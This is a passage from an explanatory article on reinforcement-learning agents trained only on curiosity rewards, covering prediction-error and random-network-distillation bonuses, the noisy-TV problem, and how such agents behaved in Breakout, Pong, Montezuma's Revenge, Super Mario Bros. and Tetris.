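# How agents driven only by novelty and prediction error behave

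## How an agent rewarded only for prediction error works

Curiosity-driven learning is a family of machine-learning methods that reward a program for encountering things it cannot yet predict. Researchers mostly use this reward as a supplement, to give a program that rarely succeeds at its task by chance an incentive to try new things. In a smaller group of experiments, it is the only reward. Programs trained this way have learned behaviors that nobody set as goals, such as staying alive in video games, keeping a ball in play until the game software broke, and, in one maze, lingering at a television that changed channels at random.

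The agent is a program trained by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current frame of a video game, and picks an action, such as a push of the joystick. The environment then returns the next observation and a number called the reward. An episode is one run from the starting state to an ending such as "game over", after which the environment resets. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise a discounted sum of future rewards, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks each reward for every step it lies ahead. At γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its size, and at 0.999 for about 90%. The agent can therefore learn to cross a stretch with little reward to reach a larger reward beyond it, if the stretch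 is not too long.

Reward for doing a task, such as points in a game, is extrinsic. Intrinsic reward is a number the agent computes from its own experience. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the usual way to combine the two as r = rᵉ + βrⁱ, where β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. A curiosity-only agent has no rᵉ, but its learning algorithm needs no change because it learns to maximize whatever reward it receives. In the largest set of curiosity-only experiments, the environment returned only the next observation, with no score and no signal that a game had ended, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*.

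### The loop and its reward

Suppose the agent sees xₜ and takes action aₜ. A world model f, the part of the agent that learns what follows from its actions, takes both and makes a prediction. It usually does not predict the next frame pixel by pixel. It predicts a list of numbers describing that frame, its features, which a second network φ computes once the frame arrives. The reward is the squared distance between the two:

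rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The world model then trains on that same step. Its error there shrinks, so the same action in the same place brings less reward next time. The policy has meanwhile shifted towards whatever brought the most reward, but as that reward shrinks, the agent has to look elsewhere. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used this version. In practice, the updates come in batches. Most of the paper's experiments ran 128 copies of the environment in parallel and collected 128 steps from each before training on all of them.

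The formula can also be read as a measure of surprisal. If the world model gives a probability to every possible outcome, the surprisal of what happens is −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ). An outcome with a predicted probability of 1 in 2 has one bit of surprisal, and an outcome with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 has about ten. If the model's probabilities follow a normal distribution centred on its prediction, with a fixed standard deviation σ, surprisal equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so ranking steps by squared error or by surprisal gives the same order.

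Prediction error doesn't measure whether the model has learned anything. Suppose a feature is set to 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however much data the agent collects. If the agent instead presses a lamp switch it has never tried, the error is large at first but close to zero after enough presses. Uncertainty about the lamp is called reducible because more data removes it, while uncertainty about the coin is irreducible. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error will therefore get more reward from the coin in the long run, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

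In a predictable world, the reward runs out as the model learns. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) took an agent that had learned by curiosity alone on the first level of the platform game Super Mario Bros. and trained it further, in the same way, on the third level. It reached a spot it could not pass. The world model already predicted the ground before that spot, so the agent received almost no reward and its policy got worse. The mean distance it covered was 319 without the extra training and 98 with it. The researchers loosely compare this to boredom. The 2018 study counters fading rewards by rescaling. It divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, and within each batch it standardises the estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. This keeps the learning signal the same size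 even when every error is small, so the policy depends more on which steps the model predicts worst than on how large the errors are.

### Hard to predict, and unfamiliar

The choice of φ determines what can count as a surprise. If φ passes the raw pixels through, an agent facing a tree in a breeze will keep earning reward from the leaves, because no model will predict their positions correctly. Pathak and colleagues use this example to motivate their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, which learns φ by training a network to predict the action taken between two successive frames from the features of those frames. Nothing in this training favors keeping details that do not help predict the action. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its squared error, times a constant, is the reward.

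Features that track the effects of an agent's actions filter out background noise but not noise that an action triggers. ICM's designers filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise while it searched a 3D maze for a goal that also carried an extrinsic reward. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score, while a variant that predicted pixels did much worse. The noise in that test did not depend on what the agent did. Hou and colleagues tested noise that did, in a simulation of a car in a valley. They added an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. An agent using the same kind of features visited 91% of the car's possible states (sorted into 100 bins) without the extra action and 13% with it.

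Random network distillation (RND), described by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, uses two networks. The first has random weights and is frozen. The second trains to reproduce the first one's output on the observations the agent meets, and the reward is its squared error on the observation just reached. The second network receives the same observation as the first, so it doesn't have to predict the future, and its error is large only where it has had little training. The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits, training the second network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new ones. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) accordingly describes RND as a soft version of counting visits.

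The coin example shows how the two kinds of reward differ. After a thousand tosses, the agent has seen heads and tails about five hundred times each, so RND gives almost no reward for either. Prediction-error curiosity gives as much reward as it did at the start, because the next toss is still hard to predict. The reverse can also happen. A world model that has learned how a counter advances will easily predict the step from 9,999 to 10,000, but RND may still reward the agent for seeing the new number for the first time.

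RND is still vulnerable to some forms of the noisy-TV problem, although OpenAI has called it "immune". A coin has only two faces to become familiar with, but noise that never repeats produces an unfamiliar observation every time. In the car experiment, Hou and colleagues found that RND's coverage fell from 45.5% to 28% once the agent could trigger random observations. Coverage fell further with ICM-style features, but it also started much higher.

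### Four causes of a wrong prediction

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction error may be high.

1. Too little data: the model has seen few examples like this one.
2. Randomness: the outcome varies even when everything the model could know stays the same.
3. A model too limited for the job, or one that lacks the information it needs. The outcome may depend on something off-screen.
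4. Failed optimisation: a good predictor exists within the model's reach, and training does not find it.

Prediction error can be high because an object is new, random, partly hidden or hard for the agent's network to learn, but it is a useful guide to exploration only when the cause is novelty. The reward is a single number that combines all four, so when an agent keeps returning to an object, high reward alone does not reveal the cause. Burda and colleagues, who studied 54 environments, point out that a poor learning algorithm or a partial view can trap an agent even in a world with no randomness.

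RND's design removes the second and third causes of prediction error, since the frozen network always gives the same output for the same input and the copy can share its architecture. The fourth cause, imperfect optimisation, remains, and the method in a sense depends on it. A perfect optimiser might find a copy that matched the frozen network everywhere, including on frames the agent had never seen, and the bonus would vanish. The digit experiment was partly a check that ordinary training does not generalise that well.

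### From 1991 to 54 environments

Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first implementation of an agent rewarded for prediction error to 1990. It used a recurrent neural network as the world model and gave the controller intrinsic reward proportional to the network's errors. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) describes how this controller gets "bored" with what the model has mastered, but objects that in a world with some randomness it will fixate on whatever is inherently unpredictable.

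The remedy in that paper was to reward the agent for expected improvement in the model's predictions, now called learning progress. In its simplest form, the reward is the model's error on a step before training on it, minus its error on the same step afterwards. The agent gets reward from the lamp while learning about it, and on average little or no reward from the coin. Schmidhuber tried a version in an artificial world of 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

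Bhaskara and Wang show that the learning-progress and prediction-error rewards can both be written as the current error minus a baseline. Ideally, the baseline would be the error that remains after unlimited training. Learning progress uses the error after one update as a rough approximation. Prediction-error curiosity sets the baseline to zero, which amounts to assuming that everything in the world is learnable.

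The well-known experiments of 2017 and 2018 went back to raw prediction error mostly because learning progress was hard to compute. Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure it, and the RND paper describes such measures as computationally demanding and hard to scale. ICM kept prediction error as the reward, which was easy to compute, and tried to improve the features used to compute it. Pathak and colleagues tested ICM without any extrinsic reward in a 3D maze built on the game Doom and in Super Mario Bros., and found that the agent explored far more than they had expected.

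The 2018 study tested the same question in 54 environments: 48 Atari games (old console games used as a standard benchmark), Super Mario Bros., two physics simulations with a juggling paddle and an ant-like robot, a two-player version of Pong, and two 3D mazes, one of which contained a television the agent could control. The agents saw the last four frames as small grey images, and most results are averages of three runs. Burda and colleagues compared four kinds of features. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, did reasonably well but were unstable. ICM's action-guessing features did well. To the researchers' surprise, so did the features of a random frozen network, and ICM's did better in only 55% of the Atari games. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to come from the prediction-error loop rather than from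 any particular way of describing a frame.

Most of the founding observations of curiosity-only agents date from 2017 to 2021. Later papers, such as those by Hou and colleagues and by Bhaskara and Wang, focus on fixing the reward. The word "curiosity" has also spread to agents built on large language models. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that this use is wrong because such a model's weights stay fixed while it works, so it varies its outputs without updating any model of its surroundings. By contrast, the agents in the 2017 and 2018 experiments began with no knowledge of the world, and everything they did came from a world model that changed as they acted.

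### How researchers observe behaviour

An agent driven only by curiosity has no task, so it has no success rate to report. Researchers usually report the game score instead. The experimenters recorded this score for evaluation and did not pass it to the agent as reward, although the digits may still appear on the screen, where a change in them can be one more thing to predict. In the main text of the 54-environment study, Burda and colleagues report that agents with ICM-style features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The appendix, which counts the games where the curious agent was ahead for most of training, gives about 71% and 67%. Beating a random player is a weak test, and these percentages don't measure the margin. In some games, curious agents did worse than random play. The researchers, who call the score "just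 a proxy", suggest that either the points had little to do with exploring or the agent explored badly, but the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

Episode length can be measured even when the score is uninformative, as when one agent plays both sides of a game. But a long episode doesn't show whether the agent survived by skill or by staying somewhere safe. For the juggling task, the researchers counted how often the balls bounced. This comes closer to measuring the agent's effect on its surroundings, but someone has to decide in advance to count bounces.

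In mazes, the natural measure of exploration is the area covered, either as rooms entered or as the share of all possible positions visited. This measure works well for exploration but misses anything an agent does while standing still. An agent that spent all day working one machine would score close to zero. For their Doom maze without extrinsic reward, Pathak and colleagues show maps of three runs by the curious agent and two by a random one. The difference is easy to see, but the maps show individual runs, not an average.

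*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) compares game score and similarity to human play with three measures that don't depend on a task. These are input entropy (how widely an agent's observations are spread), information gain (how much its experience reveals about the environment), and empowerment (roughly, how much control it has over what happens). ICM or RND agents had the highest input entropy and information gain in three of four environments. This is useful evidence that these rewards produce broad experience, though it doesn't show what the agents were doing.

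Many of the best-known descriptions of curious agents rest on people watching videos. The ant robot's built-in measure was distance along a track, which is of little use for an agent free to wander in any direction, so the finding that something like walking emerged is a judgement by people who watched the recording. OpenAI's account describes behaviour across more than 50 environments as ranging from "seemingly random actions to deliberately interacting with the environment", where "deliberately" is a viewer's interpretation. A video can show that an agent jumped over an enemy, but viewers have to infer why, usually by drawing a plausible explanation from the reward formula. Plotting the intrinsic reward alongside the video helps, because it shows whether the reward arrived when it should have if the explanation is right. Comparing two runs that differ in one ingredient, such as the same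 maze with and without a television, gives better evidence still.

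## Breakout: avoiding a restart that holds nothing new

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and scores points. The player loses a life by missing the ball, and when the lives run out the game starts again with a complete wall. Burda and colleagues included Breakout in their August 2018 study of 54 environments. Their curiosity-only agents learned to return the ball and break bricks, although nobody rewarded them for either.

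The researchers explain this by what the agent can predict. The longer a run lasts, the more complicated the pattern of remaining bricks becomes, and the world model has been trained on few of these patterns. Every game begins with a complete wall, so the model has learned to predict it well and the agent gets little reward there. Losing the last life replaces a half-broken wall with a complete one, so the policy shifts towards actions that postpone that loss. Burda and colleagues describe a general tendency in the games they tried for the agent to avoid dying, because death returns it to a beginning it has seen many times.

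### Removing the signal that a game has ended

That explanation would be weak if the training favored survival for some other reason, as ordinary reinforcement learning often does. The learning algorithm keeps a value function, a network that estimates how much discounted reward will follow a given frame. The algorithm judges an action by the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next frame. When the environment signals the end of an episode, the algorithm replaces that next value with zero, so rewards after "game over" don't count.

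Burda and colleagues point out that this signal carries a lot of information about the task. Suppose an agent gets +1 for every step it is alive and 0 when it dies. At γ = 0.99, a game that never ends is worth 100 and a game with 50 steps left is worth about 40, so the agent learns to keep the ball in play, which also breaks bricks. According to the researchers, this reward is enough for a high score in Breakout, even though it contains no information about bricks or points. A curiosity-only agent trained with the signal might play well for the same reason, with its curiosity contributing only a supply of positive rewards.

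They therefore removed the signal. When a game ends, the algorithm now looks up the value of the next frame, the opening frame of a new game, as it would at any other step. They call death "just another transition", meaning that dying is as good or as bad as the restart that follows it. The +1 reward would be almost useless to an agent trained this way, because the agent would collect +1 in the next game too, and its total would stay close to 100 however often it died.

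The researchers write that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward neglected this point. If so, some of the skill those experiments credited to curiosity may have come from the signal.

### What a restart costs

To see how large the effect of a boring restart can be, suppose the agent gets 1 unit of surprise per step at the frontier, the furthest point it has reached, and 0.1 per step in familiar territory. After a restart it needs 200 steps to return to the frontier, and the discount factor is 0.99.

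If the agent stays alive at the frontier, its discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If it misses the ball and dies, it first collects 0.1 per step for 200 steps, which is worth 0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 8.7. It then returns to the frontier 200 steps late, so discounting reduces the 100 to about 13.4. Missing the ball therefore lowers the agent's expected reward by 78%, from 100 to about 22.

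Write a for the surprise per step at the frontier, b for the surprise per step on the way back, and T for the number of steps the way back takes. Then:

cost of dying = (a − b) × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Only a − b can change sign. If the restart is as surprising as the frontier, the cost is zero and the agent has no reason to care whether it dies. If the restart is more surprising, say 1.5 per step, dying is worth about 143 against 100 for staying alive, and the agent should get itself killed. The formula has no term for death as such. (It also leaves out any surprise in the moment of dying, which can be considerable: the bonus of an RND agent in another game spiked when it lost a life.)

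An agent with a higher discount factor also loses a smaller share of its expected reward when it restarts, because it looks further ahead and 200 dull steps are a smaller part of its future. At γ = 0.999, staying alive is worth 1,000 and dying about 837, so a restart reduces the agent's expected reward by only 16%.

The example's least realistic assumption is that the frontier keeps yielding 1 unit per step forever. In training, the world model learns the frontier too. Suppose the agent is stuck in a dead end that it now predicts well, at 0.1 per step, and an unexplored branch lies 200 steps from the start. Staying put is worth 10 and dying is worth 22. The boring-restart explanation therefore predicts that curious agents avoid death while the present is more surprising than the restart, and sometimes choose it when the present is less surprising.

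### The evidence from Breakout

The claim that agents avoid dying because the restart is boring comes with no survival rate for Breakout. The appendix to Burda and colleagues' study plots mean episode lengths, a partial measure of survival, for eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., but the accompanying text discusses only Pong. Their project page offers videos and code, and the data released with the code, for the study's main comparison of features, are raw game scores. The claim therefore rests on scores, some episode lengths and videos, and the causal explanation comes from reasoning about the reward.

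Breakout is a poor game for checking that reasoning. Returning the ball postpones death, breaks bricks and keeps a moving ball on the screen, so any of these could be the source of the reward when the score rises. According to OpenAI's account of the experiments, the Breakout agent's intrinsic reward spiked when it saw a new configuration of bricks early in training, and again when it passed the level for the first time after several hours. This supports the claim that new brick patterns produce intrinsic reward, but it doesn't show that the low reward for seeing the familiar complete wall shaped the policy.

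The explanation is also incomplete, because the wall resets only when the agent loses its last life. Missing the ball with several lives left brings the restart closer but doesn't cause it, and discounting gives distant restarts little weight. At γ = 0.99, a restart 300 steps away has only about 5% of the weight of an immediate one. If agents play carefully from their first life, there is probably another reason. The most obvious candidate is that a ball in play is harder to predict than a screen without one.

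A direct test would leave the end-of-episode signal off and shuffle the bricks at the start of each game. If agents avoid dying because the restart shows them nothing new, they should then do less to stay alive, even though the paddle, ball and rules are the same. The code that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) released trains a curiosity-only agent on Breakout by default, so the main work would be modifying the game.

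### A survival bonus that needs no boredom

With the end-of-episode signal in place, curious agents have a reason to avoid death that has nothing to do with what the restart looks like. Prediction error is never negative, even after rescaling. If the return stops at "game over", every extra step alive adds something and death adds nothing. Put the agent back in its dead end at 0.1 per step. Living there is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, so the agent should cling to life in the dullest corner of the game. Without the signal, the same agent should prefer the restart, which is worth 22. (Being switched off for good is a different event from either kind of reset, since no new game follows it.)

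Researchers have studied this survival bonus most closely in imitation learning, where the reward does not depend on novelty. In one common method, GAIL, a network called a discriminator is trained to distinguish an agent's steps from an expert's, and the agent gets reward when the discriminator mistakes its steps for the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that a popular form of this reward is always positive, so it rewards the agent for not finishing, however the discriminator scores its behavior.

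One example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent could instead step back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the approach before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the step from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for the step to the goal, and close to 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. At γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards total about 0.77 for the expert's route and about 1.06 for the route with the detour, so the agent gets more reward by taking the detour.

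*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the effect in small grid worlds. With positive rewards, agents did not learn the task in any environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. In a task where an episode could end in several ways, agents with negative rewards ended their episodes sooner than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often. These results are better evidence for the survival bonus than Breakout provides for the boring restart, because the researchers varied the sign of the reward and recorded episode lengths.

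Agents trained to minimise surprise, the reverse of curiosity, can learn to seek restarts. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents with the log-probability of the current state under a model of what the agent had seen so far in the episode. In games based on the shooter Doom, these agents learned to end each episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a similar starting state. The researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training to stop this. In the block-stacking game Tetris, they continued the episode after a lost game to discourage agents from losing quickly by piling every piece into one tower.

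Either of two mechanisms would produce the tower. The first seems to be the reverse of the boring restart, since a familiar beginning attracts an agent rewarded for familiarity. The second is the reverse of the survival bonus. In Tetris the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which can't rise above zero, so each further step can only lower the total, and ending the game early stops the losses.

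### Montezuma's Revenge with and without a "game over"

The RND paper has the closest thing to a controlled comparison for curiosity-only agents. Burda and colleagues trained RND agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player explores a maze of rooms with keys, locked doors and deadly hazards. The first level has 24 rooms. They trained the agents without using the score as a reward, in two versions. In the episodic version, the return stopped at "game over", and in the non-episodic version, it ran on into the next game. They didn't randomise the starts or treat the loss of a single life as an ending. They recorded how many rooms each agent found over all of training and its average score per game.

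The non-episodic agents did better on both measures. Those with a discount factor of 0.999 found more rooms than those with 0.99, and one run found 21. The best score in four of the five runs at 0.999 was 6,700. Average scores were not consistently high. According to the researchers, this is because the agent gets points as a side effect of interacting with objects such as keys, and has no incentive to continue once those interactions become repetitive.

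To explain why the episodic agents did worse, the paper describes a player called Alice who tries a tricky maneuver to reach what may be a secret room. She will probably die in the attempt, but if she succeeds, her curiosity will be well rewarded. An episodic agent counts its future reward as exactly zero after a "game over", which may make it too averse to risk. Alice's actual penalty is having to replay an opening she has already seen. The researchers want the agent's return to reflect that boring restart, without a bonus for survival.

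Using the earlier numbers, suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.1 per step in familiar territory. Next to it is a jump that succeeds 5% of the time and leads to a place worth 1 per step. If the jump fails, the agent dies and needs 200 steps to get back to the jump. For the episodic agent, staying is worth 10 and jumping is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, so it stays. It would jump only if the chance of success were above 10%. The non-episodic agent can try again after each death, so a policy of jumping is worth about 15. It should jump whenever the chance of success is above zero, because the way back is no less rewarding than staying.

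The results fit this argument, but room counts and scores don't show how the agents died. To test whether episodic returns made agents avoid risk, it would help to know how often each version attempted a dangerous jump and how often it failed. The paper also argues for non-episodic returns on the grounds that an agent's return should include all the new states it could find in the future, in this game or the next. An agent that ignores the next game might explore less for that reason alone, even if it doesn't avoid risk.

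The gap narrowed when Burda and colleagues added the game score as an extrinsic reward. Agents with non-episodic intrinsic returns still found more rooms, but average scores were about the same. They suggest that this reward preserves useful behaviors that agents driven by curiosity alone would gradually lose.

OpenAI kept the returns from the score episodic because, if points counted across games, an agent could collect a reward near the start, get itself killed, and repeat this endlessly. OpenAI reports that a bug once made the score returns non-episodic, which the team noticed because the agent's estimates of future score looked "suspiciously periodic". This loop is specific to points, because every reset restores them. A reset doesn't make a room novel again as long as the agent's networks retain what they learned about it in earlier games.

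### Restarts in other games

If curious agents avoid death only because of what a game offers before and after it, they should die often in some games, and they do in Tetris. Berseth and colleagues trained ICM and RND agents, which seek novelty, on a board four squares wide and ten high, with three-square pieces. When the pile reached the top, the board emptied and the episode continued, so dying did not signal the end of an episode. Agents trained to minimise surprise learned to play almost perfectly, with no deaths. The ICM and RND agents created more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell during training. The results are averages over six runs, and the researchers counted deaths directly.

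The boring-restart explanation can still hold for Tetris, even though an empty board is at least as familiar as a complete Breakout wall, because a restart sets the agent back only briefly. About 13 pieces fill the board, and with T = 13 in the worked example, dying is worth 89, compared with 100 for staying alive. The layout of the game matters more. In Breakout the agent makes new patterns by surviving, whereas in Tetris it survives by clearing rows, which keeps the board low and returns it to familiar patterns, while the messy piles that lead to death are new. Consistent with this, *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that minimising surprise was a better learning signal in Tetris than a reward for clearing rows.

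Berseth and colleagues saw something similar when novelty-seeking agents controlling a simulated humanoid learned to jump off a cliff. Falling puts the body into irregular positions that standing never produces, so here the fatal jump itself provides the novelty.

When a game generates a new world for every episode, restarting comes closer to being as surprising as reaching the frontier. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which the player must find food and water, sleep somewhere safe and fight off monsters. Each episode has its own map and ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps. Hafner made doing nothing fatal in Crafter partly because players in earlier environments could often survive that way, which allows degenerate solutions to intrinsic objectives.

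The boring-restart explanation predicts that curiosity-only agents should care less about dying in Crafter than in Breakout, but still care somewhat, because lakes, trees and zombies look alike on every map. Hafner's results can't settle this, because the benchmark scores agents on 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, and not on survival. After a million steps, RND scored 2.0% and Plan2Explore, another agent trained without the game's reward, scored 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for random play and 50.5% for human experts. At that level of skill, even a record of deaths would be hard to interpret, because an agent that hasn't learned to drink will die of thirst whether or not its curiosity reward makes the next world attractive.

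More recently, *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) also used achievements to compare a new intrinsic reward, C-TeC, with RND, ICM and others. The agents played Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter, without any task reward, and C-TeC unlocked the most achievements. This count measures how much the agents discovered, so an agent could score well either by living long or by dying often and trying something different each time.

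Generated worlds have also changed how researchers define novelty. An agent in such a world needs to explore each new level afresh, so many methods reset their estimates of novelty at the start of every episode, as Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues explain in *RLeXplore* (2024). ICM and RND compare an observation with everything the agent has met in its lifetime, while E3B compares it only with the current episode. In simple navigation tasks, E3B's reward works roughly like a count of visits that returns to zero at each reset, according to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026). *Never Give Up* (2020) combines the two approaches. It rewards an agent for visiting many different states within an episode and multiplies this reward by a lifetime novelty factor, whose influence fades as training goes on.

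Once that factor has faded, the opening room is new again in every game, so the restart is no longer boring. The novelty of the first few rooms is restored after every reset, just as the points are in Montezuma's Revenge. If such an agent's returns also continued across games, it would have an incentive to use up the novelty near the start, die, and collect it again, as Burda and colleagues warned could happen with scores.

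## Pong, bowling and Super Mario: playing without trying to win

Keeping the ball in play is nearly the same as scoring points in Breakout, but not in Pong, a table-tennis game where each player slides a paddle up and down one edge of the screen. The first player to reach 21 points wins. Players score by getting the ball past the other paddle, so a long rally adds nothing to either player's score.

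### Pong: longer rallies, no push to win

Burda and colleagues used curiosity to train both players in Pong. The players shared the early layers of one network, which chose a pair of moves at each step, so in effect a single agent played against itself. The score means little in that setup, so the researchers tracked episode length instead, which rose during training. A game to 21 contains between 21 and 41 points, so closer games can only about double the episode length. Any growth beyond that has to come from longer rallies.

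The rallies eventually lasted so long that the emulator (the program that imitates the old console) malfunctioned. After a certain number of steps, it began cycling through background colors at random and stopped responding to the agent's moves, and the policy then collapsed. The researchers don't analyze the collapse, but the reward formula suggests a cause. Random colors produce prediction errors whatever the agent does, so no move brings more reward than another, and training adjusts the policy in response to noise.

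When the agent plays Pong against the game's built-in opponent, the score measures how well it plays. Its episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off. If it were learning to win, its score would keep rising and its episodes would eventually get shorter, because a 21–0 victory is quick. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent was maximizing bounces rather than points. OpenAI writes that the agent "tried to prolong the game rather than win".

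The two measured curves are the clearest evidence from these experiments that curiosity can lead an agent away from a game's objective. Presumably this happens because a bounce makes the ball's path harder to predict, while a point, won or lost, sends the ball back to a familiar start. The researchers didn't count bounces in Pong, though they did in the juggling task, where the agent learned to intercept and strike the balls.

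### Bowling and the flashing scoreboard

In Atari's Bowling, according to OpenAI, the curiosity-only agent played better than agents trained directly on the clipped score. Atari researchers commonly clip each reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same training settings work for games with very different point values. But an agent can then get the same reward for a large gain in points as for a small one, which weakens its incentive to bowl strikes. The result therefore doesn't show that curiosity is a better guide to bowling than the unclipped score would be.

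OpenAI's explanation is that the scoreboard flashes after a strike and the flashing is hard to predict. It introduces this with "We think", and reports no scores and no test of the explanation. Scattering pins are also hard to predict, and a good roll scatters more of them, so the pins alone might explain the result. Retraining the agent with the scoreboard covered would help separate the two explanations.

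If OpenAI is right, the agent bowled well because the flashing scoreboard attracted it, which is the same weakness that draws such agents to a noisy TV. If the scoreboard had flashed after balls that missed every pin instead, the agent would have had an incentive to miss.

### Eleven levels of Super Mario Bros.

Curiosity matches a game's objective best in Super Mario Bros. The player runs from left to right past gaps and enemies, and the screen doesn't scroll back, so the player mostly finds new scenery by moving toward the goal. OpenAI calls the intrinsic reward "particularly well-aligned" with advancing through the levels, since the agent can't predict the details of an area it has never seen.

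The original ICM agent of 2017 crossed about 30% of the first level of Super Mario without any reward from the game, and Yuan and colleagues got the same figure with their own implementation. Burda and colleagues trained for about 100 times as long, with a different learning algorithm, and their agent passed several levels. When they increased the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048, the agent discovered 11 of the game's 32 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

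With 2,048 copies, each round of training draws on 16 times as much play. The researchers compared the two versions by the number of network updates rather than frames played, and they explicitly do not claim that the agent learned efficiently. The result shows what a curiosity-driven agent can achieve with a very large amount of experience.

The agent beats bosses and finds secret rooms for the same reason. A boss blocks the way to a new level, so beating it leads to new sights. A secret room is often a detour that a player hurrying to the end of the level might skip, but a curious agent gets reward for the new room whether or not it helps finish the game.

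Progress through the first level alone is weak evidence for curiosity. *RIDE* (2020) reports that an agent without intrinsic reward learned a similarly good policy there after only a million frames. An agent trained on ICM's reward combined with the game's own learned more slowly and finished with a lower score than the other methods, so curiosity can compete with the objective even in Mario.

The outcome also depends on implementation details. Yuan and colleagues found that RND agents scored zero in Mario unless the images entering RND's networks were first rescaled using their running average and spread.

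### The score across 48 Atari games

Yuan and colleagues chose Mario because exploring it well "strongly correlates with task performance". This makes it useful for comparing exploration methods, but a poor guide to how often curiosity-driven agents score well in games generally. The 48 Atari games are a broader sample.

Curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the 48 games (36) with inverse-dynamics features, the kind ICM uses, and in 70% (about 34) with random features. If curious behavior had no bearing on the score, they would outscore it in roughly half the games, or 24. Both results are above that, as are the stricter counts in the study's appendix (about 34 and 32 games), so there is some agreement between curiosity and score to explain.

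But this agreement is missing in at least a quarter of the games. In some of them the agent behaved almost randomly, and in others, Burda and colleagues write, it seemed to minimize the score. They name Atlantis, where the player shoots down ships attacking a city, and Ice Hockey as games where a curious agent can do worse than a random one. They did not establish why. One guess is that in Atlantis, a city under attack looks more varied than a well-defended one.

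The margin over random play also varies widely. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* gives the points per time step that agents collected over 100 million frames in Breakout and in Seaquest, a submarine game about shooting enemies and rescuing divers:

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.007 | 0.155 |
| ICM, no game score | 0.070 | 0.179 |
| RND, no game score | 0.079 | 0.142 |
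| Trained on the game score only | 0.058 | 0.764 |

In Breakout, both curiosity-only agents collected points about ten times as fast as random play, and faster than the agent trained on the score. In Seaquest, they did about as well as random play and collected less than a quarter as many points as the score-trained agent. ICM beat random play in both games, though only slightly in Seaquest. These averages cover all of training, including the early stages when agents play badly, so they don't show how well each agent played at the end.

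### Why novelty and score often agree

Burda and colleagues suggest that these agents make progress because of how games are designed. Designers want people to keep playing, so they arrange a game as a series of lessons, with new places and challenges for players who have mastered the earlier ones. Players who fail see the same things again. An agent that seeks what it can't predict therefore has to make progress, even if it isn't rewarded for progress itself. The researchers hedge this idea with "may be" and "perhaps", and they cite work on game design to support it but did not test it.

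*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* tests this by changing what scoring does to the screen in two simple grid worlds. The novelty-seeking agent gets more reward for states that are less likely given what it has seen so far in the episode. In the first world, a maze where nothing else moves, the agent has to travel to see anything new, and it learned to reach the goal. In the second, the task is to catch butterflies that fly about at random, and the agent learned to avoid them. Catching a butterfly leaves fewer moving objects to form new arrangements.

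An agent rewarded for unsurprising states did the opposite, standing still in the maze and catching butterflies in the other world. The researchers used the same two rewards in both worlds, so this is good evidence that whether seeking novelty raises or lowers a score depends on the environment. However, they designed the worlds to bring out the contrast, and the reward measures how unusual a state is rather than how badly a model predicted it.

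Berseth and colleagues found a similar failure with ICM and RND themselves. In two scenarios based on Doom, where enemies throw fireballs at the player, the novelty-seeking agents did worse as training went on, while agents trained to minimize surprise learned to dodge. Fireballs and explosions provide variety even when the player has no skill. Berseth and colleagues argue that novelty-seeking produces meaningful behavior mainly in stable environments, where little happens unless the player does something coordinated.

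They also propose a way to measure stability. Let H(RND), H(min) and H(random) be the entropy of the observations of a novelty-seeking agent, a surprise-minimizing agent and a random one. The measure is then:

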